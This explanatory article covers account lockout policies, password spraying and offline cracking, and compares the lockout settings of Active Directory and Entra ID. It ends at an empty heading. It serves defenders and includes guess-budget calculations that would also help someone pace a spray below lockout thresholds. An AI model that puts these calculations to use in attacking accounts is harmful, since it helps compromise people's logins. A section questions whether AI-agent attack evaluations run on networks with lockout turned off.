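# Account lockout thresholds and password spraying, by human attackers and by AI agents

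## How account lockout works and why password spraying avoids it

Account lockout is a security rule that slows down password guessing by blocking logins to an account after a set number of failed attempts. For example, an account might reject all logins for 15 minutes after ten wrong tries, even with the right password. Password spraying avoids lockout by trying one or a few common passwords against many accounts, so that no account gets enough failed attempts to lock.

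Password spraying and brute force, both forms of password guessing, make up more than 97% of identity-based attacks, according to Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report, as cited in Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*. The figure counts attacks whether or not they succeed. Most attempts fail where the login also requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. But many organisations have gaps in that protection, particularly on accounts used by programs instead of people.

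### Online and offline guessing

Account lockout protects against online password guessing but not offline guessing. NIST, the US standards institute, defines online guessing as an attack in which the guesser connects to the live login service and tries passwords there. Each guess passes through a server that the defender controls, which can count failures, slow its replies or refuse to answer.

In offline guessing, an attacker first steals password hashes, which a well-run login server stores instead of the passwords themselves. A hash is the output of a mathematical function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The attacker runs candidate passwords through the same function on a separate machine and looks for a match. The login server is not involved, so it counts no failed attempts. Microsoft states in *Account lockout threshold* that the setting does not counter offline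 attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It lists only multi-factor authentication and better password policies, not lockout, as defences against "password cracking", its name for offline guessing.

A random eight-character password over 96 symbols is one of about 7.2 quadrillion (96⁸) possibilities. According to Microsoft's *Threats and Countermeasures Guide*, which dates from the time of Windows 7, a computer making a billion guesses a second can try them all in 83.5 days. Attackers can now compute many billions of hashes a second, according to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*. A typical lockout policy allows fewer than a thousand wrong passwords a day on a live account, and at that rate the same search would take roughly 20 billion years.

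Offline guessing is even faster because people do not choose passwords at random. Inspectors from the US Department of the Interior's Office of Inspector General (2023) cracked the passwords of 18,174 of the department's 85,944 active accounts, or 21%. They cracked 16% within the first 90 minutes, according to Government Executive's *Interior’s Cyber Practices Allow for Easily Crackable Passwords, Watchdog Finds* (2023). Someone with a cracked password can log in on the first try, so there are no failed attempts to count toward a lockout. AI can crack passwords too. MITRE lists a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to crack the victims' password hashes.

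### Brute force, credential stuffing and password spraying

MITRE's *Brute Force* (2017) covers any repetitive, systematic guessing at an unknown password, online or offline, with separate sub-entries for the variants. Most defenders use "brute force" more narrowly, for trying many passwords against a single account. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide for software developers, uses this narrower meaning, which is the one that contrasts with spraying. MITRE lists the same activity under "password guessing". Lockout works best against this attack, which MITRE calls risky for the attacker because it can produce a long run of failures and lock the account.

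In credential stuffing, attackers take username and password pairs leaked online after a breach at one website and try them at unrelated services, counting on people to use the same password at home and at work. MITRE considers this risky for the attacker too, depending on the organisation's lockout policy. The risk also depends on how many leaked passwords the attacker has for each person, since a single pair causes at most one failed login on its account.

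MITRE's *Brute Force* (2020) defines password spraying as trying one common password, or a short list that may satisfy the organisation's complexity rules, on many accounts to avoid lockouts. Microsoft (2020) points out that one working combination of username and password is enough to get a foothold, and that usernames are easy to obtain because most organisations build email addresses from staff names in a fixed pattern.

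### The three settings and the guess budget

Three numbers define a lockout policy. The lockout threshold is the number of failed attempts that locks an account. In Active Directory, Microsoft's directory and login system for organisations' own Windows networks, a threshold of 0 means that accounts never lock. The observation window, which Microsoft calls *Reset account lockout counter after*, is how long an account must go without a new failed attempt before the count resets to zero. The lockout duration is how long a locked account stays locked.

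Together these settings determine how many guesses an attacker gets per day, as Margosis (2014), in *Configuring Account Lockout*, explained on a Microsoft security blog. The largest number of wrong passwords that an account will take in a given time without locking is its guess budget. With a threshold of T, an attacker can make T − 1 wrong guesses and must then stop, because the next failure would lock the account. After a quiet spell as long as the observation window W, the count is back at zero and another T − 1 guesses are available. A day has room for 24 hours ÷ W such rounds, so the daily budget for one account is at most about

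(T − 1) × (24 hours ÷ W).

Microsoft's recommended baseline sets a threshold of 10 and a window of 15 minutes, so an attacker can try 9 wrong passwords in each of the day's 96 windows, or 864 a day, without locking the account. A threshold of 5 with a window of 30 minutes allows 4 in each of 48 windows, or 192 a day. A threshold of 0 turns lockout off, so there is no limit.

The lockout duration does not appear in the formula because an attacker who keeps within the budget never locks an account. It does limit an attacker who is willing to lock accounts. Margosis calculated that a threshold of 50, with the window and duration both set to 15 minutes, allows up to 200 guesses an hour, including the failure that locks the account each time. The formula is only approximate, because the account owner's mistyped passwords use up part of the budget and the owner's successful logins reset the count.

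Making 864 guesses a day can be quite effective because people often pick common passwords, though it is useless against a random one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in 2017 that 75% of UK organisations had accounts with a password from the thousand most common, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Protect Your Organization Against Password Spraying*.

Under some policies, failed logins don't expire with time. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* limits an account to 100 consecutive failures, after which the password stops working until the user registers it again. Waiting doesn't help an attacker under that rule unless the owner logs in meanwhile, because NIST recommends that a successful login reset the count.

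### Why the threshold hardly matters to a sprayer

A brute-force attacker who targets one account can make only as many guesses as its lockout threshold allows. A password sprayer spreads guesses across many accounts and tries only a few on each, which keeps every account below its threshold. If a share p of an organisation's N accounts uses the same common password, trying that password once on every account will succeed on about N × p of them. With 10,000 accounts and a share of 0.1%, that is 10,000 × 0.001, or about 10 accounts.

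The other 9,990 accounts record one failure each, so any threshold of 2 or more locks none of them. A threshold of 1 would lock all 9,990 but would not protect the ten accounts whose passwords the attacker guessed correctly. If the attacker had instead made all 10,000 guesses against a single account with a threshold of 10, that account would have locked after the tenth wrong guess.

If p is estimated from other organisations' passwords, N × p is the average number of accounts a spray would find, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.1%, that chance is more than 99.99% for an organisation with 10,000 accounts and just under 10% for one with 100. Spraying therefore works best against large organisations, though each further password tried adds to the average number of accounts found.

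At the Interior Department, 478 active accounts had the same password, a variation on the word "password" that met the department's complexity rules, Government Executive reported. That is about 0.56% of 85,944 accounts, more than five times the 0.1% in the example. The inspectors found those accounts by cracking passwords, not by spraying, and a correct password alone does not open an account that requires a second factor. But trying that password once on each account would have matched all 478, whatever the lockout threshold.

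The defender's aim is therefore to lower p. NIST requires services to check each new password against a blocklist of common and compromised ones, and advises making the list long enough to cover the passwords an attacker is likely to try before reaching the attempt limit.

OWASP advises developers to count failed logins by account rather than by internet address, so that an attacker cannot escape the count by switching addresses. But this leaves a gap, because each counter records failures on only one account. The sign of a spray is a burst of failures with the same password across many accounts, which is visible only when somebody compares the accounts.

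### What lockout costs

Lowering the threshold does little against spraying and makes it easier to lock users out deliberately. Anyone who can reach the login service and knows a username can do this by entering wrong passwords. Microsoft notes that an attacker needs no privileges or valid login, and could lock every account in an organisation. Security engineers call this a denial-of-service attack. Margosis argued that the choice of threshold offers little protection, because a script can quickly produce even 50 failures on each account. The lockout duration makes more difference. If it is short, the attacker has to keep locking accounts as they reopen, while an indefinite lockout keeps each account shut until an administrator unlocks it, which Margosis thought could be crippling.

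Most lockouts probably have more ordinary causes. People forget their passwords, or a phone keeps submitting the old password several times a minute after its owner has changed it. Margosis mentions that holding down the Enter key at the login prompt of a locked workstation can lock the account in seconds. According to Microsoft's *Threats and Countermeasures Guide*, locked accounts were the largest single source of help desk calls in many organisations.

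It can therefore be reasonable to have no lockout at all. Microsoft accepts a threshold of 0, which disables lockout, where every user must have a complex password of eight or more characters and a monitoring system alerts administrators to runs of failed logins. Other designs keep lockout but try to make it less disruptive. OWASP describes lockouts that begin at one second and double with each further failure, and Microsoft's cloud login service, Entra ID, counts failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately.

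### Agents and cyber ranges

These rules were developed to deal with human attackers and their scripts. More recently, language-model agents have also become able to guess passwords. An agent is a language model that runs commands in a loop, reads the results and chooses its next step. Its scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a plan. Researchers often test what such agents could do to an organisation on a cyber range, a simulated network for training or testing attackers and defenders, where account lockouts don't affect real users.

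Human testers on real networks have to be careful not to lock accounts. Sophos' *Account lockout policy* tells customers that before an internal penetration test (an attack that the customer has ordered), the security company asks for the lockout threshold, the observation window and the lockout duration, and its testers pace their attempts to stay under the limit. An agent needs the same three values, and if nobody supplies them, it has to think of looking them up. If the threshold is ten, an agent that tries the next password whenever the last one fails will probably lock the account within seconds.

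Accounts will lock only if the network has a lockout policy, and Microsoft's default threshold for a Windows domain is 0, which disables lockout. A test range left on that default will accept unlimited wrong passwords. An agent that repeatedly guesses at one account there may get in after a few hundred tries, and the evaluators will record a success that a threshold of 10 would have stopped. An agent that kept its guesses at each account below the lockout threshold, or cracked stolen hashes offline, would have done equally well with lockout enabled. A report that "the agent obtained a password" does not distinguish these cases. Researchers still need to find out whether agents trigger lockouts on networks that have them, and how many of the tests behind current claims about AI attackers used networks without them.

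## Active Directory: how the domain lockout policy counts failures

An Active Directory domain usually has several domain controllers, and a login can go to any of them. If each controller kept only its own count of failures, an attacker could use up the allowed attempts on one and move to the next. Active Directory therefore gives one domain controller the extra role of primary domain controller (PDC) emulator, and the others refer rejected passwords to it.

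### The path of one wrong password

Suppose that an employee mistypes a password in a domain with a lockout threshold of 5. According to Microsoft's *Account Lockout and Password Concepts*, which describes Windows Server 2003, the attempt goes through four steps:

1. The employee's computer sends the account name and a hash of the typed password to a domain controller, usually the nearest one.
2. That server finds that the password doesn't match. Its records may be out of date, since the employee might have just changed the password through another server. It forwards the attempt to the PDC emulator, which always has the current password.
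3. The PDC emulator checks the password again. If it is still wrong, the PDC emulator adds one to badPwdCount, the field in the account's directory entry that holds the number of failures.
4. The PDC emulator returns the result. The first server adds one to its own copy of badPwdCount and reports the failure to the employee's computer.

The same happens with each further wrong password. When the count reaches 5, the PDC emulator locks the account, as Microsoft's *Account Lockout Policy Technical Overview* explains.

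A lockout has to reach the other domain controllers quickly, so Active Directory sends it at once instead of waiting for the set delay that normally precedes notifying other servers of a change. Microsoft's *Details of Account Lockout Settings and Processes* calls this urgent replication. Active Directory also urgently replicates the change when an administrator unlocks an account, but by default only within the PDC emulator's own site (typically one office or data centre). An employee elsewhere may therefore stay locked out for a while after the help desk unlocks the account. Microsoft recommends unlocking it on a domain controller at the employee's site.

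A lockout stops new logins but does not end access that someone already has. Kerberos, one of the two main Windows login protocols, issues tickets that let a user reach files and services without entering the password again. Microsoft notes that a locked-out user can keep using a valid ticket until it expires, but cannot renew it. Tickets last ten hours by default, so an attacker who guesses a password before the account locks may keep some access for the rest of the working day.

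### Why servers can show different counts

Each domain controller keeps its own badPwdCount for the failures it handled and does not copy it to the others, while the PDC emulator keeps the total. If an account has two failures through controller A and two through controller B, A and B each show 2 and the PDC emulator shows 4. With a threshold of 5, the next failure through either controller locks the account, although neither has counted more than 3.

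So an attacker gains nothing by spreading guesses over several domain controllers. But anyone who reads the count from a single server can misjudge how close an account is to locking. In the example, someone who checked only server A would expect the account to lock on the third further wrong password, but it would lock on the next one. Microsoft advises administrators to query every domain controller and add up the values. This advice seems inconsistent with Microsoft's own description of the process, because adding the PDC emulator's total to the others would give 8 for four wrong passwords.

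Bugs can also make the counts differ. Microsoft documented one in Windows Server 2008 and 2008 R2 that involved a read-only domain controller, a server with a copy of the directory that it cannot change. When a user entered a wrong password there and then the correct one, the count reset to zero on the read-only server but not on the PDC emulator. Because the PDC emulator still counted the old failure, the account could lock after fewer consecutive mistakes than the threshold.

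### When the count returns to zero

The count returns to zero after a successful login, an administrator's password reset, or a full observation window with no failures. Each failure restarts the window, so the count can include failures older than the window's length. With a threshold of 5 and a window of 30 minutes, five failures spaced 29 minutes apart would lock the account, although the first and last are almost two hours apart. The guess-budget formula therefore has an attacker stop completely between rounds.

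### Wrong passwords that do not count

Since Windows Server 2003, a domain controller has compared each wrong password with the account's password history before adding to badPwdCount. If the password matches either of the two most recent previous passwords, the login fails but the count stays the same.

Microsoft introduced this check to reduce accidental lockouts, including those caused by devices that still have an old password saved. A developer who reported a bug to Samba, free software that provides Windows-compatible file and login services, saw Windows retry a password eight times within one second after a dropped connection. Without the history check, eight retries of an outdated password would exceed most recommended thresholds before the user noticed anything.

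In Microsoft's *Why doesn't a user get locked out after a number of invalid password attempts*, an administrator with a lockout threshold of 5 described users who had up to several thousand failed password attempts in 15 minutes without being locked out. The administrator suspected that the policy was inactive or that the attempts were a brute-force attack. The policy was working, and the attempts came from phones and other devices whose owners had not updated the password for a couple of months. A long run of failures on an unlocked account therefore does not prove that a domain has no lockout policy.

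The protection ends after the third password change. Margosis points out that a device with the original password saved then starts to cause lockouts, because that password is no longer one of the two most recent previous passwords. Bartlett (2013), a Samba developer trying to reproduce the behaviour, took part in a mailing-list exchange, *Has Password history check (N-2) gone away in 2012R2?*, in which a Microsoft engineer described a test of this on a domain with a threshold of 3. Four login attempts with the original password did not lock the account after two password changes, but did after a third.

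The check also helps attackers slightly. Someone who has one of an employee's previous two passwords from a leak can try it without the failure counting toward the lockout threshold. The check doesn't help an attacker who tries common passwords that the employee has never used.

### One mistake that counts several times

In Windows 2000, one wrong password could count as two failures because some programs submitted the same credentials through both Kerberos and NTLM, the older Windows login protocol. Microsoft's *How the BadPwdCount attribute works in Windows 2000 and in Windows Server* reports that this no longer happened in Windows Server 2003.

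According to Microsoft, Kerberos can also retry a login automatically while the computers negotiate an encryption type, and these retries count toward the threshold. This happens more often in organisations that run several versions of Windows. An application that keeps losing its connection can add failures too. A threshold of 3 may therefore allow fewer than three human mistakes, which matters in the dispute over how low the threshold should be.

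### Different thresholds for different accounts

Until Windows Server 2008, every user in a domain had the same lockout policy. Administrators can use Windows' policy editor to set a lockout policy for an organisational unit (a folder of accounts, such as a department's), but it affects only accounts that exist on individual computers, not the domain accounts people use across the network.

Windows Server 2008 added fine-grained password policies, which give chosen domain accounts their own password and lockout settings. An administrator applies a policy to individual users or to a global security group, a list of accounts that the domain uses for permissions. To cover a department, the administrator has to create a group of its members and update it as people move. Each policy has to specify all the password and lockout settings, and by default only domain administrators can create one.

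A domain can therefore allow different numbers of failed guesses for different accounts. Suppose most accounts lock after ten failures but a fine-grained policy locks administrators' accounts after three. A penetration tester or AI agent that checks only the domain-wide policy and stays just below ten will lock every administrator's account it tries. An organisation might also give a looser policy to the accounts that programs use, because programs with saved passwords often cause lockouts, and those accounts would then be easier to attack.

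When Windows requires a smart card (a physical card with a cryptographic key on it) for interactive logins to an account, it replaces the account's password hash with a random value. Guessing then has almost no chance of success, but an attacker could still use lockout to keep the owner out. Margosis recommended disabling lockout for such accounts, provided nobody later sets a password by hand.

### The built-in Administrator account

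Every Windows computer and every domain comes with an account called Administrator. For most of Windows' history, entering wrong passwords could not lock this account. Microsoft justifies the exemption as a way to ensure that an administrator can always log in to fix a problem. Microsoft's *Active Directory: Clarifying Domain Account Password and Lockout Policy* gives an example in which malware guesses passwords for every account and locks them all except the domain's Administrator account. Even the help desk staff who unlock accounts are locked out, and the Administrator account's holder will very likely turn the lockout policy off.

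The exemption also lets attackers make unlimited password guesses against a powerful account. Microsoft's *Accounts: Administrator account status* describes the account as a prime target for brute force for that reason. Renaming it does not fully hide it. Windows assigns each account a number called a security identifier, and this account's identifier is well known, so some tools can use it to log in without the account's name.

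In October 2022, Microsoft changed the rule for local Administrator accounts, which are the ones on individual computers. An update added a setting called "Allow Administrator account lockout", which makes these accounts subject to the same three lockout settings as other local accounts. The lockout blocks only logins over the network, such as those through Remote Desktop, so somebody at the keyboard can still log in. The setting is on by default if the update was present when Windows was first set up, but administrators have to enable it on computers that install the update later.

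The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit whose configuration benchmarks many organisations follow, recommends enabling the setting to make brute-force attacks less likely to succeed. Tenable's *Ensure 'Allow Administrator account lockout' is set to 'Enabled'*, which reproduces the CIS text, lists the recommendation for member servers (servers in a domain that are not domain controllers).

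The hosting company xneelo leaves account lockout off on new installations of Windows Server 2019 and 2022, according to its *Windows Server Brute Force Protection*. It does so because brute-force attacks are common at its servers' fixed internet addresses and can lock customers out of their own Administrator accounts. Without lockout, customers' safety depends on the strength of the password and on any other limits on who can reach the login service.

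### Windows defaults and their guess budgets

The default lockout threshold for domains has been 0 since at least Windows NT 4.0, and Microsoft still lists that default in its reference page for Windows 10 and 11. A domain controller keeps its lockout settings when it is upgraded, so an old domain that never had a lockout policy will not get one by moving to a newer version of Windows.

The October 2022 update also gave local accounts on newly set-up computers a threshold of 10 failures, an observation window of 10 minutes and a lockout duration of 10 minutes. On a new network, a local account may therefore lock after ten failures, while a domain account does not lock however many attempts fail. Testing lockout with a local account could easily lead someone to the wrong conclusion about the domain.

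The new local default allows 9 wrong passwords per ten-minute window, or about 1,296 a day, while a threshold of 5 with a 30-minute window allows 192 a day. At those rates, trying the thousand most common passwords on one account takes about 19 hours under the new default and just over five days under the stricter policy.

With a threshold of 0, the number of guesses is limited only by how fast an attacker can make them. *Windows Server 2025, security baseline* (Munck, 2025) recommends a two-second delay after each failed login over SMB, Windows' file-sharing protocol. An attacker who made one guess at a time could then try at most 43,200 passwords a day over SMB, which is still 33 times as many as the new local default allows. The delay does not cover logins through other services.

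### The dispute over the right threshold

A lockout threshold of 0 turns lockout off, so no one can lock an account, deliberately or by accident. Microsoft accepts this setting only if the organisation requires complex passwords and monitors failed logins. It advises other organisations to set a threshold high enough to allow several typing errors but low enough to stop a brute-force attack.

Microsoft has both lowered and raised the lockout threshold in its security baselines, which are sets of recommended settings that administrators can download and apply. By Margosis's account of their early history, the Windows 7 baseline used a threshold of 50. Microsoft cut it to 5 for Windows 8 and Server 2012 after discussions with CIS, the US National Security Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency. The argument was that people rarely mistype a password five times unless they have forgotten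 it, in which case they will need the help desk anyway. In 2014 Microsoft raised the threshold to 10 because its support engineers were seeing many accidental lockouts as people acquired more phones and tablets.

In January 2025 the baseline for Windows Server 2025 lowered the threshold to 3 and kept the window and duration at 15 minutes. Munck says the change raises the security bar but does not explain why the accidental lockouts of 2014 are no longer a concern. Microsoft's *Security baseline for Windows Server 2025, version 2506 now available* (2025) and the summary of the February 2026 revision list no changes to lockout.

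Microsoft has not updated its other guidance to match the current server baseline. Its reference page on the threshold still gives 10 as the baseline's recommendation, the same number that new computers use for local accounts. An older Microsoft document warned that administrators often set the threshold too low, at 3 to 5, which caused many lockouts from user error, saved passwords and network problems. The current server baseline of 3 is at the bottom of that range. An administrator following Microsoft's advice could reasonably choose 0, 3 or 10, depending on which page they read.

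The US Defense Department accepts a narrower range of thresholds. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Windows Server 2025 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) reproduces a rule under which a threshold of 0 or above 3 is non-compliant. The stated reason is that a higher threshold makes lockout less effective, though the number should still allow for honest mistakes. Because a threshold of 0 turns lockout off, the rule prohibits that option even for an organisation that meets Microsoft's two conditions.

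According to the website Active Directory Pro, CIS recommends a threshold of 5 or fewer, but not 0, with an observation window and lockout duration of at least 15 minutes each. This fits the argument about five typing errors that Margosis reports from discussions CIS took part in. The website's author also prefers 5 or fewer and considers 10 too many.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4, 2025) caps consecutive failures at 100 and lets agencies choose a lower limit. NIST says the cap balances the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering disabled accounts. In its example, a six-digit one-time code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The same number of guesses is more likely to succeed against a password, since an attacker can start with the most popular ones.

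Over a longer period, NIST's ceiling of 100 failures can be a tighter limit than a threshold of 3, because NIST's count does not expire with time. Under the Server 2025 baseline, an attacker could make 100 consecutive failed guesses on an unused account in a little over 12 hours without locking it, whereas NIST's rule would disable the password at the hundredth. An administrator could get closer to NIST's rule by setting a much longer window, up to the Windows maximum of 99,999 minutes (about 69 days). But then an ordinary user's mistakes would also stay on the count until the next successful login.

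The following table compares how many password guesses per day these policies allow against one account. The CIS row uses the loosest settings the benchmark permits.

| Policy | Threshold | Observation window | Wrong passwords per day without a lockout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Active Directory default | 0 | none | no limit |
| Windows 7 baseline | 50 | 15 minutes | 4,704 |
| Local accounts on new computers since October 2022 | 10 | 10 minutes | 1,296 |
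| Baseline of 2014 | 10 | 15 minutes | 864 |
| CIS benchmark | 5 | 15 minutes | 384 |
| Threshold of 5 with a longer window | 5 | 30 minutes | 192 |
| Windows Server 2025 baseline | 3 | 15 minutes | 192 |

An organisation with a threshold of 5 and a 15-minute window can cut the threshold to 3 or double the window to 30 minutes. As the last two rows show, either change halves the rate at which an attacker can guess without locking an account. The longer window leaves users two more attempts before lockout than the lower threshold does, although their failed attempts take longer to expire. Much of the argument is about the threshold alone and ignores the window.

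Even at 192 guesses a day per account, an attacker can make 1.92 million guesses a day across a domain with 10,000 accounts.

Research on usability has tended to favour higher thresholds. Brostoff and Sasse (2003), in *Ten Strikes and You're Out*, argued for reconsidering the usual limit of three attempts. People were struggling with a growing number of passwords, and this took up the time of administrators and help desks. With a 15-minute window, raising the limit from three attempts to ten increases the number of guesses an attacker can make against an account each day without locking it from 192 to 864, which matters if the attacker concentrates on a few accounts.

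*You Have Three Tries Before Lockout* examined the same limit with SimPass, a program that simulates how people in an organisation use passwords and how insiders and outsiders attack them. After checking that the simulation gave plausible results when more people shared passwords, the researchers varied the number of failures allowed before lockout and concluded that three might well be too strict. This result depends on the simulation's assumptions about users and attackers, so it is weaker evidence than lockout records from a real organisation would be. Still, both studies suggest loosening the limit, the opposite of Microsoft's most recent change.

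## Microsoft Entra ID: how smart lockout counts failures

Microsoft Entra ID checks logins to Microsoft 365 and other cloud services, so its login page is open to the internet. If Entra ID locked accounts the way a domain does, any stranger with an employee's email address could lock that employee out. Its lockout system, smart lockout, is designed to block someone guessing passwords while still letting the employee log in.

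### The default settings

Smart lockout is always on, whereas a new Active Directory domain has no lockout until an administrator sets a threshold. According to Microsoft, an account locks after 10 failed attempts by default, or after 3 for US government customers. The first lockout lasts 60 seconds. The count does not reset when the lockout ends, so the next failure locks the account again immediately, and the lockouts get longer if the failures continue.

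Microsoft keeps secret how quickly lockouts lengthen, to make it harder for attackers to work around them. A Microsoft training page gives only the first steps. The tenth and eleventh failures each lock the account for one minute, and lockouts are longer from the twelfth. Microsoft's *Mitigate credential attacks in Azure AD B2C with smart lockout* gives more detail about a related product that businesses use for their customers' logins. In Azure AD B2C, the first ten lockouts last one minute each, and the duration rises after every ten lockouts, up to five hours. At five hours per lockout, a persistent guesser gets about five tries a day. Entra ID evidently lengthens its lockouts sooner, but Microsoft has not published its maximum.

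Administrators can change the threshold and the duration of the first lockout, but only with a P1 licence (the first paid tier) or higher. Customers of the Chinese version, which 21Vianet operates, cannot change either. Entra ID has no setting for an observation window, and Microsoft does not document a time after which failures expire, so the guess-budget formula does not work here. After the first lockout, an attacker who is willing to lock the account must wait out at least one lockout for each further guess, so 60-second lockouts would allow at most 1,440 guesses a day. The real number must be much lower because the lockouts get longer.

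Governments have chosen different values. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Entra ID Protection*, sets a threshold of 5 to make guessing less effective and keeps the 60-second duration to limit the harm from accidental lockouts. The US Defense Department requires a threshold of 3 and a duration of at least 15 minutes, under a rule reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID must enforce the limit of three consecutive invalid logon* (2025). FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires accounts at its High level to stay locked for three hours or until an administrator unlocks them, according to Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level*.

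| Policy | Threshold | First lockout | Ceiling on guesses per day after the first lockout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default, public cloud | 10 | 60 seconds | 1,440 |
| Default, US government | 3 | 60 seconds | 1,440 |
| Australian government guidance | 5 | 60 seconds | 1,440 |
| US Defense Department | 3 | 15 minutes | 96 |
| FedRAMP High | 3 | 3 hours | 8 |

The threshold affects only the guesses before the first lockout, so it does not change the last column. Both US rules refer to three failures within 15 minutes, but the Defense Department's compliance check covers only the threshold and the duration, the two values an administrator can set.

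Tenable's *Ensure that account 'Lockout Threshold' is less than or equal to '10'* allows the public default. It warns that a threshold below 3 may cause frequent lockouts and generate so many security alerts that staff start to ignore them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar locations

Smart lockout keeps two counts for each account, one for failures from the user's familiar locations and one for failures from everywhere else. Suppose someone abroad enters ten different wrong passwords for an employee who always works in the same office. The unfamiliar count reaches 10, and Entra ID blocks logins to the account from unfamiliar locations. The familiar count is still 0, so the employee can log in at the office as usual. In a domain with a threshold of 10, the same ten failures would have locked the employee out everywhere.

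The protection is weaker for an employee who travels. A hotel is also an unfamiliar location, so the employee and the attacker share a failure count, and even the correct password fails during a lockout. Microsoft does not guarantee that smart lockout will never lock out a genuine user. The employee can end the lockout immediately by choosing "I forgot my password" in self-service password reset. Choosing "I know my password" leaves the lockout timer running unless the employee then changes the password. An administrator can also unlock the account.

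With separate counts, an outsider still gets the full threshold of guesses. Separate counts could also help someone who can guess from both kinds of location, such as an attacker who has also infected a computer in the employee's office. With a threshold of 10, that attacker could make 9 wrong guesses from each, or 18 in all, without triggering a lockout. A tenth wrong guess from the office would lock the employee out there.

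### Entering the same wrong password again

Smart lockout also stores hashes of the last three wrong passwords and does not count repeats of them. If a user types the same wrong password ten times, or their phone keeps submitting an old password, it counts as one failure.

Smart lockout compares each attempt with recent wrong attempts, so its exemption applies however old the saved password is. A domain controller's exemption for previous passwords stops covering a saved password after the third password change.

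A user who keeps cycling through the same three wrong passwords adds only three failures to the count. That is enough to lock a US government account, but not an account with a threshold of 10. With four wrong passwords, the first has dropped off the list by the time the user tries it again, so presumably every attempt counts and the tenth locks the account.

The rule doesn't help a guesser, because repeating a wrong password can't succeed and each new one adds to the count. Azure AD B2C is more lenient, counting similar passwords, such as two that differ in one capital letter, as a single try on the assumption that they are typing errors. A guesser may therefore be able to try several close variations while adding only one to the count.

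An administrator who tests smart lockout by entering the same wrong password twenty times will see no lockout and may conclude that the feature is off. Microsoft advises people who test the B2C version to make each password clearly different from the last.

### From separate data centres to a shared lockout

Microsoft runs Entra ID from many data centres, and a login can go to any of them. Each data centre used to count failures separately. Microsoft's training page *Configure smart lockout thresholds* gives the number of attempts available to someone who reaches every data centre as the threshold times the number of data centres. If there were five data centres and the threshold were 10, that would be 50 attempts.

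Microsoft changed this in 2022. Dirteam's *What's New in Azure Active Directory for April 2022* (2022) reproduces the announcement that data centres now synchronise the lockout state, so the number of failures allowed matches the threshold. The current documentation, however, states that the number may vary slightly from the threshold, but that a lockout applies in every data centre.

The old rule still appears in at least two training pages and in the B2C documentation. Both training pages call the product Entra ID, a name Microsoft adopted after the change, so they look more recent than the information in them. Anyone who relies on them will overestimate how many guesses an attacker gets.

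### When the cloud passes passwords to the domain

Many organisations use Entra ID alongside their own Active Directory domain. Some copy a form of their password hashes to the cloud, where Entra ID checks passwords itself. Others use pass-through authentication, in which Entra ID sends each password to software on the organisation's network and a domain controller checks it. With this method, a wrong password at the cloud login page also adds to the domain's count of failed logins for that account. Without precautions, a stranger on the internet could lock an employee's domain account by guessing repeatedly, and keep the employee out of the office network as well.

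Microsoft therefore advises these organisations to make the cloud lock first and stay locked for longer. The domain's threshold should be at least two or three times the cloud's, and the cloud's lockout duration should be longer than the domain's. In Microsoft's example, the cloud has a threshold of 10 and a duration of 120 seconds, and the domain has a threshold of 20 and a duration of 60 seconds. Windows does not allow an observation window longer than the lockout duration, so the domain's window is also 60 seconds at most. An attack from the internet would go as follows:

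1. The attacker quickly enters ten different wrong passwords. Entra ID passes them all on, and both counts reach 10.
2. Entra ID locks the account for 120 seconds and passes on no more attempts.
3. After 60 seconds without a failure, the domain's count returns to zero.
4. When the cloud lockout ends, the attacker guesses again and fails. The domain's count rises to 1, and Entra ID locks the account for at least another 120 seconds, long enough for the domain's count to return to zero again.

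The domain's count never goes above 10, half of its threshold, and the employee can still log in at the office.

If the domain's observation window were 30 minutes, its failure count would not have time to reset. If each cloud lockout stayed the same length, the attacker could add one failure every two minutes, and the domain account would lock about 20 minutes after the first cloud lockout. The cloud lockouts get longer, however, which would delay the domain lockout and might prevent it. Microsoft's *Configure AD FS Extranet Lockout Protection* warns of a similar delayed lockout in an older product.

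Microsoft does not explain why the domain's threshold should be at least double. One likely reason is that the domain keeps a single count of failures from familiar locations, unfamiliar locations and the office network. Under pass-through authentication, smart lockout also cannot recognise when the same wrong password is repeated, because the password is checked outside the cloud.

The advice is difficult to combine with Microsoft's other recommendations. An organisation with the default cloud settings and a domain on the 2014 baseline breaks both rules, because the threshold is 10 in both places and a lockout lasts one minute in the cloud but 15 in the domain. Copying the domain settings in Microsoft's example would fix that but would help anyone guessing from inside the network. A threshold of 20 with a one-minute window allows 19 × 1,440 = 27,360 wrong passwords a day on one account,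 compared with 864 under the 2014 baseline. It would be safer to use the threshold of 20 but keep the domain's window and duration at 15 minutes, and raise the cloud duration above that. An attacker inside the network could then try 19 × 96 = 1,824 wrong passwords a day on one account.

The Windows Server 2025 baseline sets the domain's threshold at 3. An administrator would have to set the cloud threshold to 1 to make the domain's at least twice as high, and a single typing error would then lock an account. The Defense Department's rules make this ratio impossible, because they require a cloud threshold of 3 and allow a domain threshold of no more than 3.

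### The AD FS version

Some organisations have Entra ID send users to their own login server, Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), which needs its own protection. Microsoft first added extranet lockout, which applies only to logins from outside the organisation's network. AD FS looks up the account's badPwdCount on the PDC emulator and, once the count reaches a threshold set below the domain's lockout threshold, stops passing on outside attempts until a set time has passed. The user can still log in from inside the network.

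A later version, extranet smart lockout, also distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar locations. According to Microsoft's *AD FS Extranet Lockout and Extranet Smart Lockout Overview*, AD FS adds the internet addresses in each successful login request to the user's list of up to 20 familiar addresses. It treats a later login as familiar only if all its addresses are on the list. If an attacker logs in with the right password, AD FS therefore adds the attacker's addresses too.

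Microsoft recommends a lockout threshold of 10 for AD FS and 20 for the domain, with a 30-minute window. Once an account locks, AD FS allows one attempt per window, and only a successful login or an administrator can reset the count. After the first lockout, an outside guesser gets at most 48 tries a day.

### The banned-password list

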